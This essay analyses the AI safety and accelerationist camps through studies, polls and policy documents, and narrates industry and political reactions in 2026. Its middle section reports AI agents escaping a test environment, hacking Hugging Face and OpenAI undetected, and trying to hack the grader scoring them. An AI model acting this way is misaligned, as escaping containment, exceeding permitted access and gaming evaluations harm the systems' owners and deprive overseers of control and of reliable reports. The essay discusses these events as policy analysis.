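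| | MIRI | Andreessen | DAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future | Superintelligence wipes out humanity unless governments stop it | Growth and abundance, perhaps among the stars | Technology serves marginalised communities, which may refuse it |
| Society | Everyone loses, and the labs aren't taking the problem seriously | Builders create progress and regulators obstruct it | Communities share in research and receive payment for their work |
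| Science and technology | AI takes over discovery and escapes human control | Technology can solve any material problem | Research should follow people's needs rather than the market |
| Power to change course | A brief chance for governments to agree on an "off switch" | Free markets lead to prosperity if nobody interferes | AI entrenches inequality unless people organise against it |

Oldenburg and Papyshev find determinism in all three texts. Each presents the future as largely fixed unless people adopt the remedy it recommends. They think this determinism narrows the policies that governments consider. They would rather have officials try policies on a small scale, observe the results and revise them.

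This finding doesn't help Torres much, because it puts DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, in the same position as MIRI and Andreessen. It may not show much about AI either, since nearly every call to action, whatever its subject, warns that things will go badly unless people act. Oldenburg and Papyshev also say that only DAIR makes refusal central, although MIRI wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence.

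The comparison is weakest on policy. Oldenburg and Papyshev see deterministic thinking in the European Union's AI Act, which sorts systems into risk categories in advance, in President Biden's 2023 order, which set a threshold based on the computing power used in training, and in the policies of Britain, China, Russia and Brazil. But officials can regulate by computing power because it is easy to measure, without sharing anyone's vision of the future. The timing also weakens the link, since MIRI's text appeared after both the order and the Act, although MIRI had been making similar arguments for years. Oldenburg and Papyshev call their study a snapshot, admit that they don't know how such ideas reach policymakers, and suggest that researchers interview the people involved. Three prominent texts can show what educated partisans were arguing, but a claim about policy needs evidence that someone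 in government adopted those arguments.

### Ethics and safety

Torres's map puts AI ethics far from both e/acc and EA. Bristow and colleagues think the supposed gulf between ethics and safety is a harmful simplification, and they partly blame the vocabulary. Calling only extinction a matter of "safety" implies that a biased police algorithm is no danger to the people it is used on. Calling bias a "near-term" problem may suggest that people who work on it are short-sighted, although bias will be around for the foreseeable future.

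Bristow and colleagues fear that AI could divide people as climate change and Covid-19 did, when people sorted themselves into hostile groups and political parties took up the fight. A stereotype can become true if enough people act on it. The subject was already so sensitive in 2024 that Bristow and colleagues withheld some of their references to protect individuals and didn't name the people who had commented on their drafts.

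They don't dismiss the TESCREAL critique. They borrow the philosopher John Rawls's distinction between a concept (a general idea many people can accept) and a conception (one detailed version of it). Someone can accept the concept of AI safety while rejecting a conception in which AGI is humanity's destiny. If so, a disreputable origin counts against particular ideas within AI safety, and critics have to say which ones.

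Some policies would serve both groups. In a 2023 Time article, Jan Brauner and Alan Chan argued for independent audits of AI labs. Auditors had already exposed bias in facial recognition, and Brauner and Chan thought they might also catch systems that undermine human control. Other measures do compete for priority. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing biased and toxic material from training data, which someone worried about current harms might prioritize and someone worried about extinction might consider useless.

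### An experiment on readers

Political scientists Hoes and Gilardi tested the distraction claim on 10,800 people in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. They preregistered all three, recording their hypotheses in advance so that they couldn't quietly change them to fit the results.

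They divided the participants in each experiment into four groups. One read five headlines, with short introductory texts, that portrayed AI as a catastrophic threat to humanity. Another read about present dangers such as discrimination and misinformation, and a third read about AI's benefits. The control group saw no headlines. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, so that differences in style wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first experiment, they judged how capable AI was of causing each. In the second, they judged how likely each was within ten years and how large its impact would be. In the third, they made all three judgments.

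The warnings raised people's rating of AI's capacity to cause an existential disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. They didn't reduce the corresponding rating for present harms, which rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third. The 0.12 increase could easily be chance, though, once the researchers allowed for the number of tests they had run. People considered AI more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and thought the present harms more likely.

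In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. It would have been evidence of distraction if it had held up, but the larger third experiment found no significant effect, and its estimate was slightly positive.

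Reading about extinction doesn't make people stop caring about biased hiring, at least in the short run. Five headlines are much less exposure than years of news coverage, but anyone who thinks more exposure would make people stop caring now needs to show it.

### Legislators and donors

The experiments can't settle whether legislators or donors neglect present harms. A participant could give every risk the highest rating, but a legislature has limited time for hearings and a foundation has limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals and leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

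Critics have always worried most about institutions. In Scientific American in 2023, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender accused corporate AI labs of directing regulators' attention to imaginary scenarios. That November the British government held an AI Safety Summit that emphasised existential risk, which looks like what they feared. Swoboda and colleagues consider this emphasis natural at an international meeting, just as a climate summit concentrates on warming rather than every kind of pollution. They also note that Biden's order dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk.

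In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) analysed all 18 reports they could find by American state committees on AI. The committees consistently emphasised AI's benefits more than its risks. Their discussion of risks tended to be cursory and covered only part of what academic researchers have identified. Researchers stress that harm depends on how technology and society interact, whereas the committees mostly treated each risk in isolation. If the committees paid too little attention to present harms, enthusiasm for AI is a more likely reason than fear of it. This partly supports White, who blames promises as well as warnings, but it doesn't suggest that fear of extinction dominated the agenda.

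These reports can't show what the committees would have written if nobody had warned of extinction. A comparison over time would help, and *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) describes a dataset that might allow one. The dataset scores more than 1,000 laws, standards and other documents by how thoroughly they cover 24 kinds of risk. Researchers could check whether coverage of discrimination fell as coverage of catastrophic risk rose, though they would still have to rule out a change of government as the cause.

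The evidence on funding is thinner. Bristow and colleagues report that people in AI ethics think existential risk diverts funding from present harms, and that some on the safety side dispute the imbalance. Safety advocates have had rich patrons, including Sam Bankman-Fried before FTX collapsed. But a large grant for AI safety doesn't prove that AI ethics lost money, because the donor might otherwise have given it to another cause. Brennan notes that big effective altruist funders such as Open Philanthropy divide their giving between people alive today and future generations. When such a funder spends more on AI safety, it may give less to charities that distribute malaria nets. The critics would have a stronger case if they could name foundations that moved money from research on biased algorithms to work on extinction risk.

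## The case that events, money and party politics move both sides

In September 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies asked for a slower pace within days of one another. The arguments for and against slowing AI down were already years old. The new development was that AI agents had broken into a real company's computers that summer. People who think the camps react mostly to events would start with this sequence, because it can be explained without a new rival or a new argument.

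### From the Hugging Face attack to Amodei's essay

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models internally, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research prototype. According to Inc. Russia, the models escaped an isolated test environment, reached the internet and used a chain of security flaws and stolen login details to break into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and software. The agents worked together in swarms and also hacked OpenAI without alerting anyone, according to TPR's *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a public radio guide to the dispute. About a week apart, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Both companies paused some tests while they added monitoring, as Huamani (2026) reports in *‘Gambling with our lives’*.

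On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems do what people intend, replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet.

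Money is a poor explanation for Coxon's warning. He left after four months at Anthropic, two months before any of his shares in the company would have become his, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He also said that he had never seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor. He was worried about what it would do as the pressure grew. Yet he was optimistic about cooperation, because he thought "warning shots" like the Hugging Face attack had made agreements between American labs easier to reach. (The Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* translates the whole thread.)

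Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* four days after Coxon resigned. He gives two reasons for writing it. The first is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second is the attack on Hugging Face, in which the agents went after targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the "grader" scoring them. Amodei admits that the attack is easy to dismiss because it hurt nobody and did little economic damage. But he fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same motives could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

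He proposes three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators permanent access like that of its own employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, because the law makes it difficult for competitors to coordinate.
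3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023 because researchers could not have used the time well. The models of that year couldn't carry out a cyberattack or deceive anyone to a significant degree, and he compares studying them for such dangers to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can examine. He changed his answer because the models had changed, although people on both sides of the 2023 debate were still making their cases in 2026. This is about the best evidence there could be for the outside-causes account.

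The dates support Amodei's account of his reasons, though a chief executive may flatter himself about them. In January 2026 he was still warning against "doomerism", in an essay that Zvi quotes in *On The Adolescence of Technology*. By June he had decided that transparency rules were no longer enough and wanted mandatory outside testing, with an agency able to block dangerous models. His evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had disrupted cybersecurity around the world, as The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports. In July he and OpenAI's chief scientist signed the *Pacing the Frontier* statement, according to *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»* on the Greek business site Insider.gr. TPR credits Coxon's resignation with prompting Amodei's call for a slowdown. Given what Amodei had already asked for and signed, Coxon probably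 affected the date of the essay more than its contents.

Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, agreed with the essay the same day and promised outside evaluators the same access, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the essay but thought the details still needed work. Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed "deliberate pacing". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan, and that Musk didn't suggest any policy. Still, the word "pacing" had spread in two months from a statement by employees to the heads of competing companies, some of whom belong to neither camp, as we would expect if events are driving the debate.

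### Altman in 2023, 2025 and 2026

Altman is a better test than Amodei because he has changed direction more than once. In 2023 he signed a statement naming extinction as a risk of AI and told the Senate he favoured regulating powerful models, according to The New York Times' *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington*. He also rejected the open letter calling for a six-month pause, complaining that it missed most of the technical detail and didn't explain where a pause was needed.

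The arrival of ChatGPT and GPT-4 can explain why he gave warnings in 2023, but his business interest better explains which remedy he chose. A halt on anything more powerful than GPT-4 would have let competitors catch up with the company that made it, whereas rules for powerful models would have bound those competitors too. The people behind the letter provoked a reply from him, but they don't seem to have changed his view of the danger. Two months later he signed the extinction statement alongside some of them.

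By mid-2025 Altman was arguing that major advances would be gradual and manageable. AI hadn't stopped improving, so the only new evidence that might have calmed him was two more years without a disaster. But OpenAI's circumstances had changed a great deal. Donald Trump had returned to office in January and revoked President Biden's order on AI. Within days he had announced Stargate, a $500 billion AI venture with OpenAI among its backers, according to The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda*. A company that wants enormous data centres and a friendly government has good reason to sound calm. The accelerationists' arguments are a weaker explanation, since Altman had heard them throughout 2023 and issued warnings anyway. Still, the case that business and politics changed his tone rests almost entirely on timing, and he may have believed what he was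 saying.

Altman's shift in 2026 followed an accident at his own company. After the Hugging Face attack, he said on a podcast that AI development might have to slow down to give society time to prepare. He compared the attack to science fiction and said no earlier incident had affected him so strongly. OpenAI stopped training one of the models involved. The Brazilian magazine Exame's *Sam Altman diz a funcionários que a OpenAI está aberta a desacelerar* (2026) reports that in July he also said he had talked to White House officials about the need to adjust the pace. In the week of Coxon's resignation, he told his staff that OpenAI was open to slowing down, possibly together with other labs. Exame's article appeared on 11 September, the day before Amodei's essay.

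So neither Coxon nor Amodei can have started the change. Amodei did influence what Altman promised, because Altman adopted the idea of embedded evaluators on the day Amodei proposed it. But the two were business competitors who by then agreed about the danger, so this is little evidence about whether the acceleration camp and safety advocates influence each other.

In 2026, Altman had business reasons both to support and to oppose limits on powerful AI. After a Chinese company released Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download, OpenAI's head of strategic foresight, Dean Ball, said such models could undermine the leading labs' business. Those labs therefore have a commercial reason to want limits. Altman suspected that some people were using real risks, perhaps unconsciously, to argue for leaving control with a few companies. But he also confirmed that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public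 in 2026 and would put safety first. On the Monday after he endorsed pacing, shares in SoftBank, one of OpenAI's main investors, fell 13% in Tokyo, according to *奥特曼：控制AI开发不等于停止* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

The accident best explains the timing of this last change, because Altman had faced the same critics and much the same commercial pressures a few months earlier without calling for a slowdown.

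### What Sacks and Trump were replying to

Writers such as Bolt (2026), in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, defend David Sacks's reply to the companies that they could slow down without waiting for Washington. It's a fair point, and Amodei's second step is meant to answer it, since a company that slows down alone will fall behind, and companies that agree to slow down together may break the law. But that reply was about the remedy, not the evidence. On the evidence, according to Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the backlash was a coordinated "psyop" tied to the coming elections and to competition from open-source AI.

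Trump went further on 14 September, calling the danger a hoax and posting that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", as AP reports in *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (2026). He listed AI risk with the Russia investigation, climate change and his own impeachments. He argued that a slowdown would please only China and kill "the Golden Goose". A week later he promised to be careful and to let the Justice Department "rein things in if we have to", in a post quoted in Townhall's *President Trump Says AI Will Be Bigger Than the Internet* (2026). These statements do not explain why people shouldn't worry about agents that hack a company without instructions.

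Trump's position fits his interests. AP notes that AI construction has accounted for a large share of economic growth in his second term. The New Republic reports that he has also spent millions of dollars on shares in Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies with AI projects. Basu thinks Trump has been an accelerationist from the start but now takes the boom more personally. If so, the summer's events gave him something to reject but didn't change his position.

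Party politics gave Trump conflicting incentives. Rahm Emanuel, a Democrat and former White House chief of staff, used Amodei's essay to accuse him of having "nodded off", which gave Trump a partisan reason to dismiss it. Yet more voters agreed with the companies than with him. In a Politico poll that Townhall cites, a plurality of Americans favoured pausing development of more advanced models, and 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. A president who wanted only to win the November elections might have promised new rules. Growth, allies in the industry and his feud with the Democrats seem to have mattered more to him.

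The Defense Department's criticism of effective altruism is harder to explain by money or party alone. The department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, along with "The United States will continue to be AI DOMINANT!" Scribner (2026) reports in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that Emil Michael, an under secretary there, told Fox News that effective altruism and the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. In *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign*, Gold (2026) writes that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy. The philosopher Peter Singer, whose work inspired the movement, recalls in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz* that he at first took the department's post for satire.

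Blaming effective altruism had some basis. Open Philanthropy reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and several of Anthropic's early employees and funders had ties to the movement. The conservative Washington Free Beacon's *Hey Dario* (2026) calls Amodei an effective altruist, but he has never identified as one. Musk, who agreed with Amodei, had spent heavily to get Trump elected. Effective altruism doesn't explain why Musk, Altman and Nadella all wanted a slower pace that September.

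It does match what Sacks had been saying for almost a year. In November 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that he blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", which he described as a $1 billion plot by effective altruist billionaires. That was eight months before the Hugging Face attack. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cites critics who call the attacks on effective altruism a distraction from growing public concern. Whatever the motive, officials responded to new evidence by attacking an old opponent. Money and politics can account for Trump's refusal to slow down, but the opponent account better explains the language of that refusal.

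### The charge of self-interest

The simplest commercial explanation for what the companies did in September is that they wanted attention and favourable rules. If so, we would expect them to have carried on much as before once the attention faded.

Google, whose head of AI had supported Amodei's essay, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had confidentially filed a draft prospectus. On 19 November, ahead of the expected sale, Amodei spoke at the Nasdaq stock exchange's studio in New York, as a photograph in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* shows.

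Anthropic and OpenAI also acted on the promise about evaluators. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had received employee-like access. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI described agreements with METR and three other organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays.

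At the end of November Amodei announced larger sacrifices. Anthropic had put off the main training run of its next model from November to January to improve the model's security and alignment, and had paused the general release of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse. It had also started waiting 14 days before letting a newly trained frontier model help with research on its successors, except for safety work. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he said that no security incident had caused the delay. He called a delay of six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

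Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argued that rules aimed only at labs with large legal teams let those labs write the rules and keep competitors out. He also objected that Amodei had devoted pages to aligning AI and none to aligning the officials who could switch it off. The draft rules that Anthropic published in June partly address the first objection. They would apply only to developers that train very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Start-ups like Argil would be exempt. Anthropic would have to comply from the beginning, and a start-up trying to overtake it would eventually have to comply too.

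The companies' critics in government disagree about whether regulation would help the companies. Business Standard's *Sick conspiracy against AI, data centres* quotes a post in which Trump assumed it would ruin them, asking when industry leaders had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". Vice President JD Vance thought it "a little bit weird" that the companies were begging for rules, and suspected a "Trojan horse" that would benefit them.

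Amodei defends Anthropic by saying it has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead to do what it thought right. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the safety advocate Zvi Mowshowitz only partly accepts this. He replies that Anthropic makes short-term sacrifices only some of the time, and that circumstances sometimes leave it no choice. He objects more deeply to its strategy of building the most advanced AI to set a good example, because other companies may copy its safety practices but also have to race to keep up with it.

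Self-interest explains what Amodei proposed better than when he proposed it. In the September essay he promises that coordinated pacing would give developers more time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That is attractive to a company near the front, which would keep its position if everyone slowed down together. But Anthropic would have benefited from this in 2024 or 2025 too, and Amodei didn't ask for it then. The approaching share sale might explain why he spoke up in 2026, if warnings make a company look powerful to investors, though SoftBank's investors, at least, did not take them as good news.

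### Opposite conclusions from the same summer

Money and party only roughly predict people's positions. Jensen Huang of Nvidia opposes a slowdown, as one would expect of someone who sells chips. But the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta disagree with one another, though all are competing to build advanced models. The New York Times reports that Google's Sundar Pichai wants guardrails without a slowdown, and that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg has warned that rules delaying American models would give China the lead. Among Republicans, House Speaker Mike Johnson resisted quick legislation, while Senator Josh Hawley demanded that Altman provide details of the Hugging Face attack as part of a formal investigation. Even within Anthropic, Hubinger thought Coxon was right and kept his job.

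Altman and Zuckerberg both see danger in concentrated control of AI, but they want opposite responses. Altman fears that one person or company could use an extraordinarily powerful AI to impose its views on everyone, according to Exame's *Podemos perder o controle para a IA se corrida superar segurança* (2026). He concludes that the leading companies should slow down and that governments should coordinate. Zuckerberg, who worries about AI being concentrated in a few companies, wants to give more people access to the technology, although he has signalled that Meta may not openly release its most powerful models.

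The attack on Hugging Face couldn't settle such disagreements, because its importance depends on what happens next. Amodei thinks a similar swarm may be able to take over the internet within a year, so he treats a nearly harmless attack as a warning. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, could accept every fact about the attack and see a security failure that engineers know how to fix. Sacks, who thought that rich donors had manufactured the public's fear, could treat the alarm as more of their work. All of them had these expectations before July, and drew them from the visions of AI's future that the outside-causes account treats as secondary.

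## Whether the arguments changed in answer to the rival

If rivals helped form the visions that people brought to the attack on Hugging Face, their influence was large after all. Readers can look for that influence by comparing what each side wrote at different dates.

Writers who are answering a rival can be expected to change the passages the rival attacked and leave the rest alone, as activists in New York did after Anita Bryant's campaign. If events and audiences matter more, writers should also change passages that nobody attacked, and people outside the dispute should make similar changes. Under the shared-worldview account, both camps may drop slogans and policies but should go on assuming that AI will soon surpass human abilities.

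### From a six-month pause to a conditional ban

The Future of Life Institute, on the side of restraint, published two well-known demands two and a half years apart. The first, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), called for a six-month pause that outsiders could verify, and a government moratorium if the labs didn't act quickly. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety rules, strict enough to make any system that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter didn't require the pause to last until the rules were ready.

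The Future of Life Institute's one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do it safely and keep control, and "strong public buy-in". This demand is narrower than the 2023 letter's because it covers only superintelligence, but the ban could last for decades. It would also let the public block development, whereas the 2023 letter had said only that such decisions shouldn't be left to "unelected tech leaders".

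The reasons became blunter. The main text of the 2023 letter asks whether people should develop "nonhuman minds" that might replace them and whether they should risk losing control of civilisation, but it never mentions extinction. The introduction to the 2025 statement names extinction, along with threats to national security and losses of freedom, civil liberties and dignity.

Most of the prominent signatories in 2023 were professors or technology executives. Several, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, signed again in 2025. New signatories included the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, President Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, Prince Harry and an adviser to the Pope. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* highlights Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader and one of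 Donald Trump's earliest supporters. The themes of freedom and dignity suited this group better than the theme of nonhuman minds.

Accelerationists had given the institute good reason to avoid the word "pause". Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed the 2025 statement, complains in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that people had spent years using the 2023 letter as a "club" against anyone worried about advanced AI, including people who had never wanted a pause. The institute's launch announcement, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, sounds like a reply to accelerationists. It says the signatories want "secure innovation" rather than slower AI development. In it, Russell denies that the proposal is a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense", and the former White House official Jon Wolfsthal objects to framing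 the discussion as a struggle between "doomers and optimists".

But the institute had been offering reassurance from the start. Seven months before Andreessen's manifesto, the 2023 letter said it was not calling for a halt to AI development in general, and looked forward to a long "AI summer" in which people would enjoy the systems they already had. Nine days after the date on the letter, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) answered several objections, including two typical of AI ethics: that the letter fed hype and that it ignored present harms. The institute also responded to the objection that other countries would catch up, saying that six months was too short for that.

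By October 2025, competition with China had become a standard objection to any slowdown, and a ban with no end date needs a different answer to it than a temporary halt does. Yet neither the statement nor its introduction mentions another country. If the institute had rewritten its demand mainly to answer accelerationists, it would very likely have addressed that objection.

Changes outside the dispute explain more. By 2025 a limit set at GPT-4 would have covered models that hundreds of millions of people were already using, and several companies had openly made superintelligence their goal. Silicon Valley had also not heeded the first demand, according to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025). The new conditions may have come from public opinion. In a poll that the institute released with the statement, 30% of American adults said nobody should ever develop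 superhuman AI, and another 34% said developers should wait for confirmation that it was safe and controllable. If the institute had these results before it finished drafting, it could have written the sentence to match them.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, guessed instead that the drafters had added the conditions to win over sceptics such as Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who later joined OpenAI. If so, they misjudged Ball, who said he would have kept quiet about a demand never to build superintelligence. He objected to "until proven safe" because he couldn't see how research could continue under such a rule.

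### From the cosmos to China

E/acc's founders wrote about thermodynamics, and in October 2023 Andreessen was still inviting people to become "technological supermen" (Fortune, 2023). Two years later, the most powerful advocates of acceleration were talking about beating China. In January 2026, David Sacks warned that pessimism could make America lose the race, according to Fortune (2026). *The AI Doomers Have Awakened a Sleeping Giant*, an opinion article published in Dossier that September, claims that economic abundance and "American sovereignty" are at stake. It calls Amodei's plan for international coordination a "U.N. for AI" and a "Paris Climate Deal 2.0". American conservatives were attacking the United Nations and climate agreements long before anyone proposed pacing AI development, so this vocabulary probably came from party politics.

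Some of the newer arguments had been made before. Andreessen's essay of June 2023 already promised cures, denied that AI would cause mass unemployment and called Chinese dominance of AI the greatest risk. When Amodei warned in 2025 that AI might soon eliminate up to half of entry-level office jobs, Sacks and his podcast co-hosts accused him of hype and predicted that start-ups would create plenty of new work. They were answering a rival by name, but any defender of AI would have had to address jobs, because voters worry about them.

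Talk of China combines two ideas that have different causes. The first, that China will win if America slows down, is a rebuttal to proposals to slow down, so safety advocates helped to provoke it. The Future of Life Institute was already answering it in March 2023. The second, the ambition to dominate AI, doesn't depend on safety advocates. In April 2025 Trump signed an order on "restoring America's maritime dominance", although no movement wants to slow down American shipbuilding. He would probably have said much the same about AI if nobody had asked for a pause, especially after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model that January.

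The tone also changed partly because different people were speaking. A government adviser would probably talk about national power whatever e/acc's founders had written. Some of these officials also don't share the founders' expectations. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI who dismissed the 2025 statement as a "Stop AI" letter, doesn't expect even AGI any time soon, according to Mowshowitz. The shared-worldview account therefore fits the accelerationist texts of 2023 better than what officials said two years later.

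To tell whether arguments changed, and not just the people making them, researchers have to follow the same people over time. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) did this for seven prominent AI executives, scoring their texts for a strongly pro-technology ideology and for balance. Five of the seven became more committed to the ideology, and four of those five became less balanced. This is weak evidence of a trend, since seven coin tosses produce at least five heads about 23% of the time. The study also found that Sam Altman moved from a moderate text to an extreme one within a year. It warns that the audience, the occasion and recent events can change how people write without changing what they believe.

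Sacks's phrase "Doomer Industrial Complex" is a clearer case of a reply. He introduced it in November 2025, modeled on the "military-industrial complex" that President Eisenhower warned about in 1961. Earlier that year he had tried a clumsier version, the "AI Existential Risk Industrial Complex", after Barack Obama shared claims about AI and job losses. Sacks took the term "existential risk" from his opponents and applied it to critics worried about job losses, which aren't an existential risk.

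Sacks took his evidence from the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, as Roytburg (2025) explains in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*. Weiss-Blatt had mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk and traced much of their money to a few donors. Sacks added a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents thought the benefits of AI outweighed its harms, against 39% of Americans, and blamed "propaganda money" for the gap. But China and the United States differ in many ways besides charitable donations. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, replied that most people worry about cheating, bias and jobs rather than the dangers the donors emphasise.

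The phrase would be meaningless without safety advocates, but they don't seem to have changed the policy Sacks wanted. Roytburg reports that Sacks had long favoured leaving the industry alone. By September 2026 he was using some of the safety advocates' language. He still called the alarm a "panic", but he told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that the risks could be managed and that he wanted to "proceed safely". Three years earlier, Andreessen had listed risk management among his enemies. But the Hugging Face attack was in the news and an election was near, so Sacks had enough reason to sound careful even if he hadn't listened to his critics.

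### Buterin's "d/acc"

Vitalik Buterin answered Andreessen with a view he called "d/acc", set out in a 10,000-word essay, "My techno-optimism", according to Fortune (2023). Before publishing it, he collected comments from people on both sides, including Krishnan, then a partner at Andreessen's investment firm, and Nate Soares, who ran MIRI.

Buterin begins with the balance between attack and defence. Where attacking is easy, people must either live in constant danger or submit to a protector who may never give up power. Where defending is easy, as in mountainous Switzerland, they can be both safe and free. He therefore wants people to speed up defensive technologies first, in four areas:

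- sturdier infrastructure, such as internet connections that survive a war;
- protection against disease, such as better air filters and faster vaccines;
- computer security;
- tools that help people agree on what is true, such as the notes that users of X can attach to misleading posts.

An air filter protects whoever breathes the air, and nobody can do much harm with it. Governments can therefore encourage technologies like this without first deciding whom to trust.

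Effective altruists already called this principle "differential technology development", and Buterin credits them with it. He agreed with e/acc that many people die when useful technology, such as new medicines, is delayed. But he thought e/acc's supporters, in their enthusiasm for weapons, took for granted that America would always use them well. He was equally suspicious of plans to protect the world by giving a few people great power over AI. OpenAI's board had just fired Altman without properly explaining why, and the staff had sided with Altman.

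Buterin chose the name in response to e/acc, but the ideas behind it are older. He had been funding defences against pandemics since 2021, a year before e/acc began. The new name helped those ideas spread. 80,000 Hours, which interviewed him, advertised a programme called "def/acc" that paid people's living expenses for 12 weeks while they looked for co-founders and ideas for defensive technology companies.

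Buterin later changed his position. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) writes that the most compelling objection to his first essay came from the AI safety community. These critics argued that his plan might work if strong AI were half a century away, but that AGI might arrive in three years and superintelligence three years after that. They said people couldn't build all the defences in time, so governments would also have to slow the dangerous work. Buterin admitted that he had offered no specific way to do this, and he proposed two for use if the danger proved both serious and near.

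He would start with legal liability. The people who use an AI system would bear much of it, because they decide what the system does, but the companies that develop or offer the system could be liable too. He also suggests making owners liable for any equipment that an AI takes over during a catastrophe, which would give them a strong reason to secure it.

If he became convinced that liability wasn't enough, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. Large-scale AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies signed a new authorisation every week. The bodies would have to authorise all the chips or none, so they couldn't favour one country or company. He preferred measures like these to rules based on training costs, like those California had tried to introduce in 2024. DeepSeek had just trained an excellent model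 for about $6 million, far below the $100 million threshold in California's bill.

In the same text, Buterin also reorganised his ideas around the goals of surviving and thriving, because he felt that his hopes for the future had been poorly connected to his case for defence. He doesn't credit any critic with that change. He says critics persuaded him only on regulation, where his position moved towards theirs. AI's rapid improvement during 2024 may have made him more receptive, but it doesn't explain why he answered their argument in particular.

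### Amodei on "doomerism"

Dario Amodei also distanced himself from both sides in January 2026, eight months before he called for pacing. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he complained that accelerationists and safety advocates had both failed to give people something inspiring to fight for. He had already warned against treating AI as a prophecy of salvation, and he now advised readers to "avoid doomerism", by which he meant both the belief that doom is inevitable and quasi-religious thinking about risk.

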